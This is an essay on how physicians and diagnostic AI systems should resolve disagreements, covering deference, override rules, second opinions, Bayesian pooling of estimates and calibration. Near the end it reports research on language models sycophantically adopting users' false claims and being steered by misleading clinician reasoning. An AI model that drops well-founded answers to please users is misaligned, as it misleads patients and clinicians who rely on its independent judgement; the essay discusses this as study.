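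Finally, Wachter objects that the article neglects what physicians contribute besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Whyte likewise said that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. These are good reasons to keep physicians involved in care, but they don't show that a physician's diagnosis should override a conflicting one from a better system.

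### Weighing the output

Lange's alternative to preemption is a *total evidence view of deference*, on which a system's output counts as one reason among others. It may be a very strong reason, but it doesn't cancel the rest. Lange turns this into a rule for users of a system with a proven advantage. They should defer by default, but withhold deference or reconsider it in any of four situations:

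- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself. For example, the patient is a child and the developers tested the system only on adults.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as repeated false alarms on images from one model of scanner.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

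Read loosely, these conditions let a physician reject almost any AI output. Almost every physician has noticed something about the patient that isn't in the records. A hospital with several AI systems can often find one that gives a different answer. And a physician who considers themselves comparably reliable can treat any disagreement as an exception.

The wording gives some protection, because meeting a condition permits the physician to reconsider but doesn't show that the output is wrong. Lange suggests that a user with new reasons can either give them to the system and ask for an updated assessment or weigh them against its conclusion.

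One could tighten the condition about independent reasons by asking the physician to name the finding, explain why the system probably lacked it, and say how strongly it counts for or against the diagnosis. The emergency physician can do this, because the examination showed little sign of a clot, the system had no access to it, and such findings are half as probable in patients with a clot as in patients without one. That justifies an estimate below 50%, but going back to 11% would mean ignoring the records.

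This stricter test would exclude a hunch that the physician can't put into words. Pozzi and colleagues would see that as a loss, because they value the tacit knowledge that comes from years of practice. A hunch can be evidence if the physician's hunches have usually been right, but few physicians keep a record that would show this.

On a strict reading, the conditions have the opposite problem. Suppose a radiologist and a more accurate system read the same scan and disagree. The scan is of a familiar type, the system has no known fault, nobody else has given an opinion, and the radiologist has no extra information. None of the conditions applies, so the radiologist defers, as preemption recommends. Yet Lange defines the total evidence view as integrating the output with the user's own reasons, and the radiologist's reading is surely one of those reasons.

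In the model, a radiologist who adopts the system's answer and disregards their own will be 90% confident in it. But when the two disagree, the system is right in only 18 of 26 cases, or 69%. Preemption and weighing both favour the system's answer, but weighing leaves the radiologist less sure of it. A 31% chance that the answer is wrong may well justify another test even if a 10% chance would not.

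Lange also argues that weighing the output protects physicians' skills, because they have to keep looking for reasons to doubt the system. EMARKETER reports that the *JAMA* authors expect AI to erode those skills and count this as a further reason why physicians will fall behind. The two positions are compatible, because skills may survive if physicians do their own reasoning, but not if they merely confirm that no exception applies.

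For now, the default of deference applies to few AI systems. Lange thinks few meet the requirements for an authority, which include sustained accuracy and continuing checks on reliability. Narrow imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### The right to overrule

Laws and professional guidelines mostly protect the physician's power to overrule an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. In 2024, the AMA recommended that, with few exceptions, AI models have a human in the loop who can override them. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance also says that clinicians should be able to override a system's decisions. The Montreal Declaration of 2018 says that a human being should make the final decision,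 where time and circumstances permit, whenever it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation.

The AMA restated its position in August 2026 with a new framework, in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Physicians seem to agree. EMARKETER reports that in a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% said physicians should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI. The survey measured what physicians want, but not how often they are right when they overrule AI.

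Every AI system will sometimes fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so someone at the bedside needs the power to override it. According to Pozzi and colleagues, an override also allows a quick decision, keeps a person answerable for it, and may make patients more willing to accept AI.

They complain that the texts don't specify when to use this power. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline, states that people should be able to overrule predictions "when necessary", which leaves the user to decide what is necessary. A physician who dislikes algorithms may then override a reliable one. To show that overriding can cause harm, Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously hurt after a person overruled a computerised safety system. They found no documented medical equivalent, so the example shows only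 that the danger is possible.

A defender of these texts could reply that they were meant to permit overrides, not to instruct physicians to make them. A train passenger may pull the emergency brake, but nobody concludes that passengers should pull it whenever they disagree with the driver. That reply seems right, so the right to override settles who may act on a disagreement but leaves open what the physician should believe.

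The idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons, offers one criterion for when to overrule a system. Some philosophers define it as a requirement that systems respond to the moral reasons of the people they affect. Pozzi and colleagues explain in a footnote that, on this view, people should override a system whose decision conflicts with those reasons, for example because it is incompatible with a patient's values. This criterion is useful for treatment decisions but less so for diagnostic questions, such as whether a patient has a clot.

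In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) offer more help with diagnoses by asking what caused the conflict. They imagine three patients with suspected breast cancer. For the first, the physician has copied down the wrong treatment history, but the system has the right one. For the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in someone who feels well. In both cases, the solution is to go with the side that made no error. For the third, the system finds early cancer and the physician finds none, but neither has made an obvious error and the physician can see how the system might have reached its result.

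They call only the last case a *meaningful disagreement*. Here the physician may still decide against the system, which they call the "prerogative to be wrong", but must have reasons. They argue that rejecting a reasonable suggestion from the system without reasons is as problematic as doing the same to a colleague's second opinion, even if the physician is willing to take full responsibility for the result.

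The physician should first look for an error on either side, such as a wrong date in the history or the wrong patient's images. This will probably resolve many disagreements. If the check finds no error, the physician has learned only that the disagreement is hard to resolve.

### Asking a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a procedure for such cases, which they call the *rule of disagreement*. It works as follows:

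1. The physician in charge makes a diagnosis before consulting the system.
2. The system makes its own diagnosis.
3. If the two agree, the system's answer counts as confirming evidence and nobody needs to do anything more.
4. If they conflict, the physician asks another physician for a second opinion.
5. The two physicians exchange reasons, and the physician in charge settles on a diagnosis and takes responsibility for it.

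The rule offers a way around the reconciliation problem because another physician, unlike an opaque system, can exchange reasons. The physician could adjust the system's settings until it gives a more sensible answer, but the system would then no longer provide an independent check. According to Kempt and Nagel, the physician is left having to justify departing from an opinion they can neither question nor change.

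The rule could also save work. In Germany, a second expert routinely checks the first physician's diagnosis in breast cancer screening. If an AI system did this check instead, and a second physician reviewed only the cases where it disagreed with the first, the model's 100 patients would need 26 human second opinions rather than 100.

Suppose the second physician is also right 80% of the time, makes mistakes unrelated to the others', and casts the deciding vote. The final diagnosis will then be right for about 93 of 100 patients, compared with 90 for the system alone. But if the second physician always makes the same mistakes as the first, the two will outvote the system whenever it disagrees with them, and the diagnosis will be right for only 80. A colleague who trained in the same department and hears the first physician's opinion before looking at the scan may be closer to the second case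 than the first.

Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time. Treatment for pulmonary embolism works only if the patient gets it promptly. Dr. Parker would be taking a side by starting the drug while waiting for a colleague, because the disagreement is about whether to give it to this patient, who has a small clot and a history of bleeding. The objection is serious in emergencies but weaker in screening, where a day's delay usually matters little.

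Pozzi and colleagues also point out that the second physician may hold a third opinion. If the system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants and Dr. Parker recommends none, a colleague might suggest thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves clots, leaving three recommendations and no majority. Kempt and Nagel wrote the rule for diagnoses, and this can't happen with a yes-or-no diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment, so their objection limits its scope but doesn't refute it.

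In *Agree to disagree*, a 2022 reply to Kempt and Nagel, Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand argue that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, applying when physician and system agree as well as when they disagree. The embolism paper, which they also co-wrote, develops this point by noting that a physician and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. The agreement may then make the physician more confident in a mistake, which other researchers have called *false confirmation*. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that, without knowing who is right, demanding a justification only when the two disagree is unwarranted.

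That conclusion goes too far. In the model, the physician is wrong in 18 of the 26 disagreements, but in only 2 of the 74 agreements. If colleagues' time is scarce, it makes sense to spend most of it on the disagreements. But the figure of 2 depends on the assumption that the physician's and the system's errors are unrelated. A system that learned from physicians' diagnoses may have learned some of their mistakes too, in which case more of the agreements will be wrong. A hospital could check by sending a random sample of agreements to a second physician.

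Kempt and Nagel discuss two other weaknesses in their rule. A busy physician may look at the system's answer before forming their own, in which case the agreement means little. Kempt and colleagues later expand on this temptation, noting that a physician who lets the system answer first and then agrees never has to defend a disagreement. Kempt and Nagel propose extending professional ethics to address this, which seems weak compared with software that hides the answer until the physician has entered their own. The rule also assumes that a second physician is available. Where there are no doctors, Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for some diagnosis outweighs their concerns.

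### A disagreement without a single authority

Pozzi and colleagues reject deference, overruling and second opinions as general policies, although they accept that each is sometimes appropriate. They think all three wrongly assume that someone must have the authority to settle the matter. Deference gives this authority to the system, and the other two give it to physicians.

Their embolism case is meant to show what this leaves out. The hypothetical system, PE-TER, has been in routine use for more than five years and performs about as well as clinicians. The full dose it recommends and the close monitoring Dr. Parker prefers are both defensible. Untreated acute embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but some studies suggest that small clots like this one may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily. Clinical guidelines give no definite answer.

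Dr. Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. This would be a compromise between obeying the system and overruling it. The system's recommendation made her reconsider doing nothing, and what she knew about the patient kept her from the full treatment. Pozzi and colleagues write that a physician could also suspend judgement, repeat a test, collect more evidence, revise their view of a disease's stage rather than its presence, or refer the patient to another specialist. They add that the disagreement gives Dr. Parker a duty to tell the patient openly that there is an embolism and that the right treatment is uncertain.

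This helpfully corrects the model, in which every question has two answers and one of them is right. But a middle option isn't better merely because it lies in the middle. A short course could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding while giving too little protection against the clot. Whether it is the best choice depends on how well short courses work in patients like this one, and the advisers' disagreement provides little evidence about that.

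The other difficulty is that Pozzi and colleagues give physicians little guidance. They criticise override rules for leaving unclear when to override, but they also conclude that no standard protocol should cover all disagreements, and they leave more explicit criteria to future research. A physician may find this no more helpful than being told to override the system "when necessary". Their distinction between sources of disagreement does offer some guidance. If the system lacked some evidence, the physician can supply it or adjust for it. If the physician and the system would accept different risks, the patient's preferences should decide. If they read the same evidence differently, the physician still faces the problem that the track-record argument and the total evidence view were meant to solve.

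### Responsibility is not evidence

The physician has to answer for a wrong final decision, because the system can't. EMARKETER notes that liability rules generally assume that physicians exercise independent judgement when they use AI. To argue that responsibility matters in disagreements, Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with the physician's diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

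If a colleague dies in an accident after giving a diagnosis, that diagnosis is no less likely to be right, and the physician should be as worried about their own answer as they were when the colleague was alive. Likewise, the fact that a system can't be sued or blamed is a reason for a person to make the final decision, but it isn't a reason to think that the patient has no clot.

Responsibility properly affects what the physician does with a credence. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

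$$pB > (1-p)H \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the physician should treat when the probability $p$ is above 10%. For a patient who bleeds easily, the harm might be three times as great, which raises the threshold to 25% without changing $p$. Because the physician is responsible for the patient's welfare, they have to get the values of benefit and harm right, and may need to ask the patient about them.

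Fear of blame can also lower the threshold. A physician who overrules the system and misses a clot may expect more trouble than one who misses it with the system's agreement. If the physician counts avoiding that trouble as a benefit of treating, the total benefit might rise from nine times the harm to nineteen times, and the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%. Some patients would then get a drug for the physician's protection rather than their own. Worry about liability may also tempt the physician to tell themselves that the clot was likely all along, which would distort their credence.

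Kempt and colleagues suggest reducing this pressure by separating responsibility from blame. They think that if two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis and only one consulted a system, that physician deserves less blame for the error, having used the best means available. Both are still responsible for the diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues also want physicians to be able to disagree with a system without fear of blame if they turn out to be wrong. A physician with that freedom could record their actual estimate of 30%, explain why it differs from the system's 50%, and order the scan anyway.

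## How far should each estimate move?

The physician's 11% and the system's 50% both started from 20%, and each reflects evidence that the other party lacks. To combine them, each party can treat the other's estimate as one more finding with its own likelihood ratio. The records have a ratio of 4 and the examination has a ratio of 1/2. If the two are independent, both ratios apply to the prior odds of 1 to 4:

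$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4 \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Both estimates should end at odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Each changes because of evidence it had not included. The records quadruple the physician's odds, and the examination halves the system's.

"Independent" here means that among patients who have a clot, the records don't help predict what the examination will show, and the same is true among patients who don't have one. Across all patients, the records and examination findings are still somewhat correlated, because both are related to clots.

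Neither party needs to see the other's evidence, because dividing the other's odds by the shared prior odds gives its likelihood ratio. In general:

$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{physician's odds} \times \text{system's odds}}{\text{shared prior odds}}$$

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a rule of this kind, which they call *Upco*. The simplest version just multiplies the two odds, which suits people who would be at 50% without their evidence. For people with common background knowledge, they also divide by the odds based on that knowledge. In their example, a group of friends in Southern California all know that 80% of days there are sunny, so a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday adds nothing to what the others knew.

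Leaving out the division would be a serious mistake in the embolism case. Multiplying odds of 1 to 8 by odds of 1 to 1 gives 1 to 8, so the physician would stay at 11% and treat the system's 50% as no information, even though it is two and a half times the rate among similar patients.

According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Franz Dietrich showed that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, which is what the physician wants to do with the evidence in the records.

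### Why not take the average?

The average of 11% and 50% is 31%, which is close to 33% only by coincidence. If the examination had pointed towards a clot, with a ratio of 6, the physician's estimate would be 60% and the system's would still be 50%. Averaging them would give 55%, so the physician would become less confident on learning that the records also point to a clot. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%, and both estimates should rise to that.

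Counting patients shows how two moderate estimates can combine to give 86%. Suppose 100 of 500 patients have a clot, and records like these occur in 40% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without, a ratio of 4. That leaves 40 patients with a clot and 40 without, which gives the system's estimate of 50%. Suppose also that examination findings like these occur in 60% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without, a ratio of 6. Of the 80 patients with such records, 24 with a clot and 4 without one also have these findings, so 24 of the 28 patients with both, or 86%, have a clot.

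Easwaran and colleagues call it *synergy* when a combined estimate lies outside the range of the original ones, as it should for Christensen's peers at 0.92 and 0.91. In a similar case of Christensen's, two doctors are independently 97% and 96% confident in the same drug dose, and Upco combines their estimates to give 99.8%. Averaging can't produce synergy, because an average always lies between the original estimates.

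Averaging also makes the result depend on whether the physician and the system combine their estimates before or after accounting for a new test. Suppose the patient has a D-dimer level with a likelihood ratio of 0.08. If they average their estimates first and then account for the test, the result is 3.4%. If each accounts for the test first, their estimates are about 1% and 7%, which average to 4.2%. Multiplication gives 3.8% in either order, as long as the test counts only once. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) make a related argument that someone who reads several newspaper columnists, and whose opinion shouldn't depend on the order of the columns, has reason to multiply rather than average.

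*Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) reports an established result that, when the parties share a prior, no choice of positive weights makes averaging their estimates match Bayesian updating, except in trivial cases.

With three or more possible diagnoses, the two methods can differ even on which one is most likely. Suppose embolism, pneumonia and heart failure are equally probable at first. The physician then gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the system gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging makes all three equally likely again. Multiplying the two probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 30%, 40% and 30%. Pneumonia, which was neither party's first choice, is now the most likely, because each party has evidence against the other's first choice. Easwaran and colleagues use these numbers to show that the combined probability of one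 possibility should depend on the probabilities both parties give to the others.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain what it would take to avoid this dependence. When there are three or more possibilities, weighted averaging is the only rule that leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and makes the combined probability of pneumonia depend only on the two individual probabilities of pneumonia. They think averaging can be justified as a fair way to represent the members of a group, but not as a way to reach the opinion that the evidence supports. Such fairness may matter to a committee, but a patient has little reason to care whether the physician and the software had an equal say.

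Still, averaging has a good practical record. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed such rules in *Combining Probability Distributions*, and Clemen (1989) concluded in *Combining forecasts* that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that averaging, which is common in medical diagnosis, frequently beats more sophisticated methods because these tend to overfit, or pick up accidents in past data. Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that each one is correct, so a wrong ratio can badly distort the result, while an average stays between the two estimates.

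### When both have used the same evidence

Now suppose that the physician skips the examination and reads the same records as the system. Both arrive at 50%, and the combined estimate should also be 50%, because neither has evidence that the other lacks. Multiplying would apply the ratio of 4 twice and wrongly give 80%.

Dietrich and List make the same distinction. The group should keep the opinion its members all hold when everyone has the same information and interprets it in the same way, but not when each person's information is private. If several climate experts each reach 90% from a much lower starting point, using separate evidence, the group should end above 90%.

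If the parties disagree about shared evidence, as with the radiologist's 20% and the system's 80% for the same scan, what matters is who reads such evidence more reliably. One rule for this situation is *geometric averaging*, which averages the odds by multiplying them and taking a root. For a yes-or-no question, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for the system:

$$\text{combined odds} = (\text{radiologist's odds})^{1-w} \times (\text{system's odds})^{w}$$

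Equal weights give 50%. A weight of 3/4 for the system gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and a weight of 1 means adopting its 80%. If both parties give the same estimate, geometric averaging doesn't change it. Geometric averaging also gives the same result whether both parties see a new test result before or after combining their estimates. The formula doesn't determine $w$, which has to come from the two readers' records on similar scans.

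The table applies three rules to the two pairs of estimates from the embolism case. The averages use equal weights.

| Rule | 11% and 50% | 50% and 60% | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 31% | 55% | The aim is a fair compromise |
| Geometric averaging | 26% | 55% | Both have the same evidence and read it equally well |
| Multiplying odds, then dividing by the prior odds | 33% | 86% | The evidence is separate and the prior is shared |

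Easwaran and colleagues suggest another approach to shared evidence, combining opinions about what the evidence supports. In their example, two meteorologists study the same data, and both are certain that it supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. One is 75% confident that it supports 60%, and so gives a 55% chance of rain. The other is 75% confident that it supports 40%, and so gives 45%. Both should move to 50%. If both had given 55%, their agreement would make it 90% likely that the data support 60%, so each should move up to 58%. The estimate could never pass 60%, however many meteorologists agreed, because that is the most the data could support. If one of them were a perfect judge of such data, the other should adopt that person's figure.

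This limit disappears when the evidence settles the question for anyone who reads it correctly, as the restaurant bill does and a clear scan of a large artery roughly does. If two readers' mistakes on such a scan are unrelated, their agreement is strong evidence even though they looked at the same image. In the earlier model of 100 patients, the physician and the system were both right on 72 and both wrong on 2, which gives odds of 36 to 1, the physician's 4 to 1 multiplied by the system's 9 to 1. Records, however, can leave even a perfect reader unsure whether there is a clot.

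### Partial overlap

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose the patient had a clot five years ago, and that this doubles the odds of another. The patient tells the physician about it, and it is also in the records. The physician's ratio of 1/2 then consists of 2 for the old clot and 1/4 for the examination. The system's ratio of 4 consists of 2 for the old clot and 2 for everything else in the records. The estimates are still 11% and 50%, but the old clot should count only once:

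$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times 2 = \frac{1}{4}$$

The answer is now 20% rather than 33%. The earlier formula still works if the odds in the denominator include everything both parties have used, which here means the 20% prior and the old clot.

With overlap, the physician's estimate moves less, from 11% to 20%, but the system's moves more, from 50% to 20%. The examination was stronger evidence than the physician's 11% suggested, because it had to outweigh the old clot. So overlap doesn't always make the other party's opinion less important.

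What if nobody can say which findings overlap? Easwaran and colleagues suggest using weights as exponents. If five people's opinions are worth only as much as three independent ones, each gets an exponent of 3/5. With an exponent of 1/2, the system's ratio of 4 shrinks to 2, and the physician correctly arrives at 20%. But the same discount on the physician's ratio would leave the system at 41%. Easwaran and colleagues admit that they don't know of a simple formula for correlated opinions in general. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* develops a measure of overlap and separates two influences on whether AI helps: how much its output adds to what the person already knows, and how far the person misuses it. (Treating overlapping sources as independent, or *correlation neglect*, is one such misuse.)

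Sometimes one party has all of the other's evidence and more. If the physician enters the examination findings and the system uses them properly, its new output should be 33%. The physician should adopt that figure outright, because the physician's own odds then appear on both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancel. Likewise, a physician who has examined the patient and read the records as well as the system did has no reason to move towards its 50%. Once both have arrived at 33%, repeating it to each other adds no evidence, although repeated exchanges raise other problems.

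### Poor calibration

The calculations so far use both estimates as stated. A more careful approach treats each estimate as data from a source with a known pattern of errors, much like a laboratory test. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this a supra-Bayesian procedure and contrasts it with averaging.

To apply it, the hospital looks up earlier patients for whom the system gave about 50%. If only a third of them had a clot, the physician should read the output as odds of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 1. Its likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2, and the physician should move from 11% to 20%. If two thirds had a clot, the ratio is 8 and the physician should move to 50%.

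The physician's estimates need the same check. Suppose that among the patients this physician puts at 11%, the true rate is 20%. That is the same as the rate before the examination, so this physician's 11% adds no information and the system's estimate should stay at 50%. A hospital that checks only the system's calibration cannot tell how far the system's estimate should move.

Some sources consistently give estimates that are too high. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the home team. They recommend finding the fan's break-even point, the estimate that gives no evidence either way, and judging the fan's other estimates against it. If a system's break-even point is 40%, an output of 30% is evidence against a clot, even though it is higher than the 20% prior.

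A system from another hospital may have a different break-even point because clots were rarer there, as with the system that started from 11.7% and gave about 35%. A physician who compares that 35% with 20% will get a ratio of about 2 and move only to 21%. Comparing it with 11.7% gives the ratio of 4 again, which takes the physician to 33% as before.

Physicians often give a verdict without a probability. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers combine a person's choice of category with a model's probabilities by using a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts the person's verdicts against the truth. If a physician says "no clot" for 40% of patients who have one and 80% of patients who don't, the ratio for that verdict is 40% divided by 80%, or 1/2, and the system should again go from 50% to 33%. If the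 same physician says "clot", the ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, and the system should go from 50% to 75%.

The table has to come from patients similar to the one being diagnosed, because accuracy can differ greatly between groups. Grote and Keeling describe a standard scale for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that researchers developed in the 1960s with a white British population. The scale accounts for little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. In Grote and Keeling's hypothetical example, an algorithm is correct for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. If it is equally accurate within each group for patients with and without the condition, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9 for a Black patient and about 2.3 for a white patient.

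*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) sets two conditions for a person and a machine to do better together than either does alone: they must be calibrated, and they must make different mistakes. The paper describes earlier research on recognising objects in photographs, where people were more accurate than the machines but a Bayesian combination of the two did better still, so even the less accurate party's estimate can be useful.

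### When nobody knows the error rate

A new system may have no track record at this hospital, which leaves the physician with an output of 50% but no likelihood ratio. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue in *Inertial Updating with General Information* that ordinary Bayesian updating isn't defined in such cases, because the user has no credible idea of how the output depends on the truth. Inventing an error pattern doesn't help much, since they prove that almost any revision is consistent with Bayes' rule under some assumption about how the output was produced.

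Their alternative is to accept the message and otherwise change the estimates as little as possible. Suppose a physician thinks a treatment has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of partly helping and a 20% chance of curing the patient. An AI system reports that 80% of similar patients improved. The physician lowers the chance of no improvement to 20% and keeps partial improvement twice as likely as a cure, so those chances rise to about 53% and 27%. A physician who only partly trusts the system would choose estimates between the old and new ones.

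In the embolism case, this rule moves the physician to 50% with full trust in the system and to 31%, the plain average, with half trust. So averaging has a second justification, as a cautious response to a source with an unknown error rate. The more the physician trusts the system, though, the less the examination influences the estimate, and at full trust it has no influence. That is reasonable if the system had the examination findings, but a physician who knows it didn't should use that knowledge.

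People seem to find this way of revising natural. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, and then showed them an AI recommendation. On average, participants changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a confident opinion. Those who were more than about 62% confident that someone was over 21 hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed. By Bayes' rule, agreement from an informative and independent source should have made them more confident. The pattern was the same among participants told how accurate the AI was. However, fewer than half of the individual participants clearly had a cut-off above which agreement hardly affected them.

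The physician can also use a range. If the physician thinks the system's ratio is between 2 and 6, the revised estimate is between 20% and 43%. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) includes imprecise probabilities among the main ways to combine opinions. A range is often enough to make a decision.

### When does a revision change the patient's care?

Suppose the scanner isn't available until morning, and the physician has to decide whether to start anticoagulants tonight. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the physician's estimate of 11% already justifies treatment, so moving to 33% doesn't change the decision. If the threshold is 25% because the patient bleeds easily, the physician would not have treated at 11% but should treat at 33%.

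This makes choosing weights easier. A threshold of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the physician starts from 1 to 8, so the system's evidence has to multiply the odds by at least 8/3, or about 2.7. The physician only needs to know whether the true ratio is above 2.7 after allowing for overlap and poor calibration, not whether it is 4 or 5. If the old clot accounts for half of the system's ratio of 4, the remaining 2 is too weak and the physician should not treat.

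The system's odds are 1 to 1, so by the same calculation, the examination would need a ratio below 1/3 to bring its estimate under the threshold. If the evidence is independent, a ratio of 1/2 should lower the system's estimate by 17 percentage points, but a recommendation to treat should not change.

Errors near the treatment threshold matter little. Suppose treatment gives 9 units of benefit to a patient with a clot and does 3 units of harm to a patient without one. If 26 out of 100 patients have a clot, treating them all gives 234 units of benefit and 222 of harm. If 24 have one, it gives 216 units of benefit and 228 of harm. A small error in the weights could move the estimate from 24% to 26% and reverse the decision, but the expected gain or loss is only about 12 units per 100 patients.

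Decisions about further testing also have thresholds. With the same D-dimer result as before, the physician's own estimate would fall below Roy and colleagues' 2% cutoff for stopping the search, but the combined estimate would be about 4%, so the patient should have the scan.

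## Should the AI system change its estimate when the physician objects?

If the records and the examination are independent, the system's estimate should fall from 50% to 33% for the same reason that the physician's should rise from 11% to 33%. But a physician is more likely to type "I don't think this is a clot" than a likelihood ratio, and the system's developers have already decided whether that sentence can change the output.

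They may have decided that it can't. The system then keeps showing 50%, and the physician alone combines that estimate with their own judgment. This design is reasonable, so anyone who wants the system to revise its estimate too needs to explain how that would help.

### Why the estimate should move

The physician may have information that the system lacks. Even an unexplained "no clot" is evidence when it comes from someone who has just examined the patient. In the confusion-matrix example, that verdict alone lowered the system's estimate from 50% to 33%.

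The physician could make the same adjustment in their head, but the system's estimate remains available after the conversation. The night team may read it, and other software may use it to decide who is scanned first. A model may also be better at combining the evidence. Heart failure can make legs swell too, so a swollen calf is weaker evidence of a clot in a patient whose records show heart failure. A model that has learned from thousands of such patients can allow for this, but multiplying two separate ratios ignores it.

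A hospital that chooses the model least likely to give in to physicians may get one that also ignores good reasons to change its estimate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that language models defer to users' false claims through a generally useful process, revising an answer in light of new information in the conversation. The process fails when the user's word counts for more than the evidence behind it. This failure is hard to separate from useful revision. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggested answers much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted far fewer suggestions from apparently trustworthy sources (27% against 98%).

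### Why it should stay where it is

One worry is that the system may already have influenced the physician. Suppose the physician sees the system's 50%, correctly moves from 11% to 33%, and then tells the system that its estimate is too high and should be 33%. If the system treats the 33% as an independent opinion and compares it with the 20% prior, the 33% will count as evidence for a clot, with a ratio of 2. The system will then raise its estimate to 67%, even though the physician said 50% was too high.

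This problem affects probabilities more than verdicts. Suppose half of the physicians who would have said "no clot" switch to "clot" after seeing the system's output, whether or not the patient has one. In the confusion-matrix example, this halves the rate of "no clot" verdicts from 40% to 20% among patients with a clot and from 80% to 40% among patients without one, so the ratio is still 1/2. But the physicians' agreement is now much weaker evidence, because they say "clot" for 80% of patients with one and 60% of patients without, and the ratio for that verdict drops from 3 to 1.3. The system should therefore still take a physician's objection seriously after the physician has seen its output, but agreement at that point adds little.

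The system also has trouble telling an expert from a novice. If an expert's "no clot" has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the estimate should fall from 50% to 20%. If a novice's objections are no better than guesses, it should stay at 50%. An average ratio would be wrong for both. A language model has only the text to go on, and anyone can type "I'm a cardiologist". Shapira and colleagues found that the way a source is described greatly affects how far models move. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer, most models moved nearly as far as when the tool itself returned it.

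Hospital software identifies who has logged in and could attach that person's record on similar cases, if anyone has kept one. Even a rough warning may help. In simulations reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), models lost accuracy when given misleading clinician reasoning, but regained much of it when told that the clinician was unsure or inexperienced.

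Based on the numbers below, I think the strongest reason for the AI system to keep its estimate is that an estimate that changes when the physician objects is no longer an independent check.

In the earlier model of 100 patients, the physician and the system disagree about 26, and the system is right about 18 of those. If the system adopts the physician's answer in a random half of the disagreements, 13 of them disappear. The system was right in nine of those 13, so both sides now agree on the wrong answer for those nine patients. The share of agreements that are wrong rises from 3% (2 of 74) to 13% (11 of 87). Kempt and Nagel's rule calls in a second physician only when the two conflict, so it would miss all nine.

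The revised figure is also no longer the output the manufacturer tested. Validation studies usually measure what a system produces from a fixed set of inputs, while the 33% also depends on this physician's objection. But that is a reason to test revised estimates too, with physicians of varying skill, rather than forbid them.

### Findings, arguments and bare dissent

How much these worries matter depends on what the physician has actually typed.

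Suppose the physician objects because of a new finding, such as that the calf isn't swollen. The system should revise its estimate by the finding's likelihood ratio, as it would for a laboratory result. The physician's disagreement makes no difference, since the same finding from a physician who agreed with the 50% estimate would justify the same change. The finding must not already be in the records, and the physician must have examined the calf properly, because a careless examination has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. If the system is a classifier with no input for the finding, it can't revise, so the physician has to make the adjustment.

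An argument about known findings is different, because it adds no facts about the patient. Suppose the records show a fast heart rate, which the system counted as doubling the odds of a clot. They also show that the patient used a salbutamol inhaler an hour earlier. The physician points out that salbutamol speeds up the heart. If this fully explains the heart rate, the system should remove the doubling, which lowers the records' ratio from 4 to 2 and the estimate from 50% to 33%. If the system had already allowed for the inhaler, it should not change its estimate.

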